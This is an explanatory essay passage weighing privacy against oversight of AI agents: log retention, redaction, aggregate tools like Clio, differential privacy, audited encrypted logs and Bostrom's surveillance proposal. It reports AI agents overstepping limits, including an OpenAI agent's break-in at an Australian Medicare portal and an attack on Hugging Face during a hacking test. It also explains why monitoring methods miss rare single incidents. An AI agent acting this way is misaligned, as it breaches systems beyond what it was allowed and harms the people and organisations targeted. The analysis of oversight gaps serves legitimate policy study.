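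People can also ask a company to erase data about them. The company can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, or if European or national law requires it to keep them. An American court order doesn't count as such a requirement, which may help explain why the 2025 agreement released the European conversations. Data protection law can also override the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

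Deleting records quickly can make an incident harder to investigate. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. That agent was running inside OpenAI, which still had the records. If a business customer's agent had done the same thing, OpenAI would have deleted its copy of the records after 30 days under the policy it described in 2025, or kept no copy at all if the customer had a no-storage agreement. Investigators would then have had to rely on whatever the customer had kept.

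A sensible compromise would be for the bank to keep a record of the assistant's actions, with times and model versions, for a year, and to delete the text of messages after a month unless somebody has raised an alarm or a complaint. Elena's deleted draft would soon be gone, but the bank would also lose the ability to rerun the assistant's decision, which requires the exact text the assistant had read.

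### Hiding names, reporting patterns

Removing identifying details to protect privacy can also make records less useful as evidence. In December 2025, OpenAI delivered the 20 million conversations after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang said this left the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January, but in a motion for sanctions the publishers, calling themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), complain that it still hid many of their own names and web domains, which they needed to search for. They also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of logs and misleading the court. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*), and in August it asked the judge to reject the motion (Moreno 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright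 MDL*).

Lighter redaction can leave people recognisable. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary, argues that much "anonymized" data can be connected back to individuals with only a little work. With every name removed, Elena's log would still describe a bank employee who has a scan on Thursday and whose colleague is in the middle of a divorce, so Tom would know who she was. A redacted log can lack details an investigator needs and still identify the person in it.

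Another method is to show analysts patterns across conversations but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic described one such tool, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group. Clio drops groups below a minimum size, so analysts see descriptions only of larger ones. They can notice, for instance, that many accounts are requesting nearly identical spam, which no single conversation would reveal. But if the minimum is 50 users, analysts won't see a single case of an assistant sending one customer's file to a stranger.

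Differential privacy makes the protection mathematically exact. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that are identical except for one person's data, and let M be the program that publishes a result r. The program satisfies the definition if, for every possible result,

Pr[M(D) = r] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) = r]

With a small ε, the result is almost equally likely whether or not Elena's data are in the set, so nobody can learn much about her from it. For a count of people, the program can do this by adding random noise, typically of size 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the published figure is within about 6 of the true one 95% of the time.

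Suppose the bank counts the employees whose assistants sent files outside the company last week. If the true number is 400, a published figure of 396 or 405 is good enough, and the bank would easily notice a rise from 200. If the true number is one, because an attacker has hijacked Elena's assistant, the published figure might be 4 or −2, and the bank couldn't tell it from zero. More computing power wouldn't help, because the method is designed to conceal any one person's contribution. A regulator can use it to learn whether a problem is spreading, but not who acted in a particular case or why.

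A company can instead keep full, encrypted logs and let investigators open particular runs, recording each time they do. This preserves the evidence, but investigators can open only the runs they have some reason to suspect. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a broad review of past runs, and a rule requiring specific suspicion for each run might have left it undiscovered.

### Watching everyone

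A proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom goes in the opposite direction and would give up most of people's privacy to keep dangerous technology under control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning good or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

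The argument then runs roughly as follows. In any large population, a few people would use such a weapon whatever the consequences for themselves. If they are one in a million, there are about 8,000 of them in the world. The threat of punishment wouldn't deter them, and punishing them afterwards wouldn't undo the destruction of a city. So if a black ball of this kind is discovered and nobody can suppress the technology, somebody has to stop these people before they act. Since nobody knows who they are, that means watching everyone.

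In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom imagines each person wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send help or police. Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis is true, civilisation would probably not survive without policing of this sort and much stronger global government. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that governments should build this system now, and he acknowledges that the system could strengthen a tyranny.

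This scheme has the same problem with rare events as the bank's monitor. Suppose the software catches 99% of the 8,000 plotters in a year and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 real plotters and about 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for each plotter, and miss 80 plotters, any of whom could destroy a city. Bostrom's defenders can fairly say that 80 attacks are much better than 8,000, and that a false alarm might take only a minute of an officer's time. This holds if officers look carefully before they act, but with 8 million innocent people to clear and a city at stake each time, some would detain people first.

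Abuse is harder to measure. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency reported to a senator 12 confirmed cases in ten years of employees deliberately misusing its surveillance powers, some of them to spy on lovers. That is few for such a large agency, but several came to light only because the employee confessed, and nobody knows how many went undetected. Bostrom's officers would be under surveillance too. The main difficulty is the people in charge of the whole system, who could use it to find their opponents before they organized, and nobody might then be able to remove them.

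The scheme is also poorly suited to controlling AI agents, because the tags record people rather than what the agents do. A tag might record somebody telling an agent to attack a hospital. If every OpenAI employee had worn one in the summer of 2026, the recordings would have shown people starting an authorised hacking test and, on June 27, deciding to let it run. That would help to establish who knew what, but the attack on Hugging Face itself took place between computers, with nobody in the room. As long as only a few companies can build the most capable models, a government can inspect those companies instead, and courts applying the Bărbulescu test look for less intrusive methods of this kind. Inspection would become harder to rely on if anyone could download such models for free.
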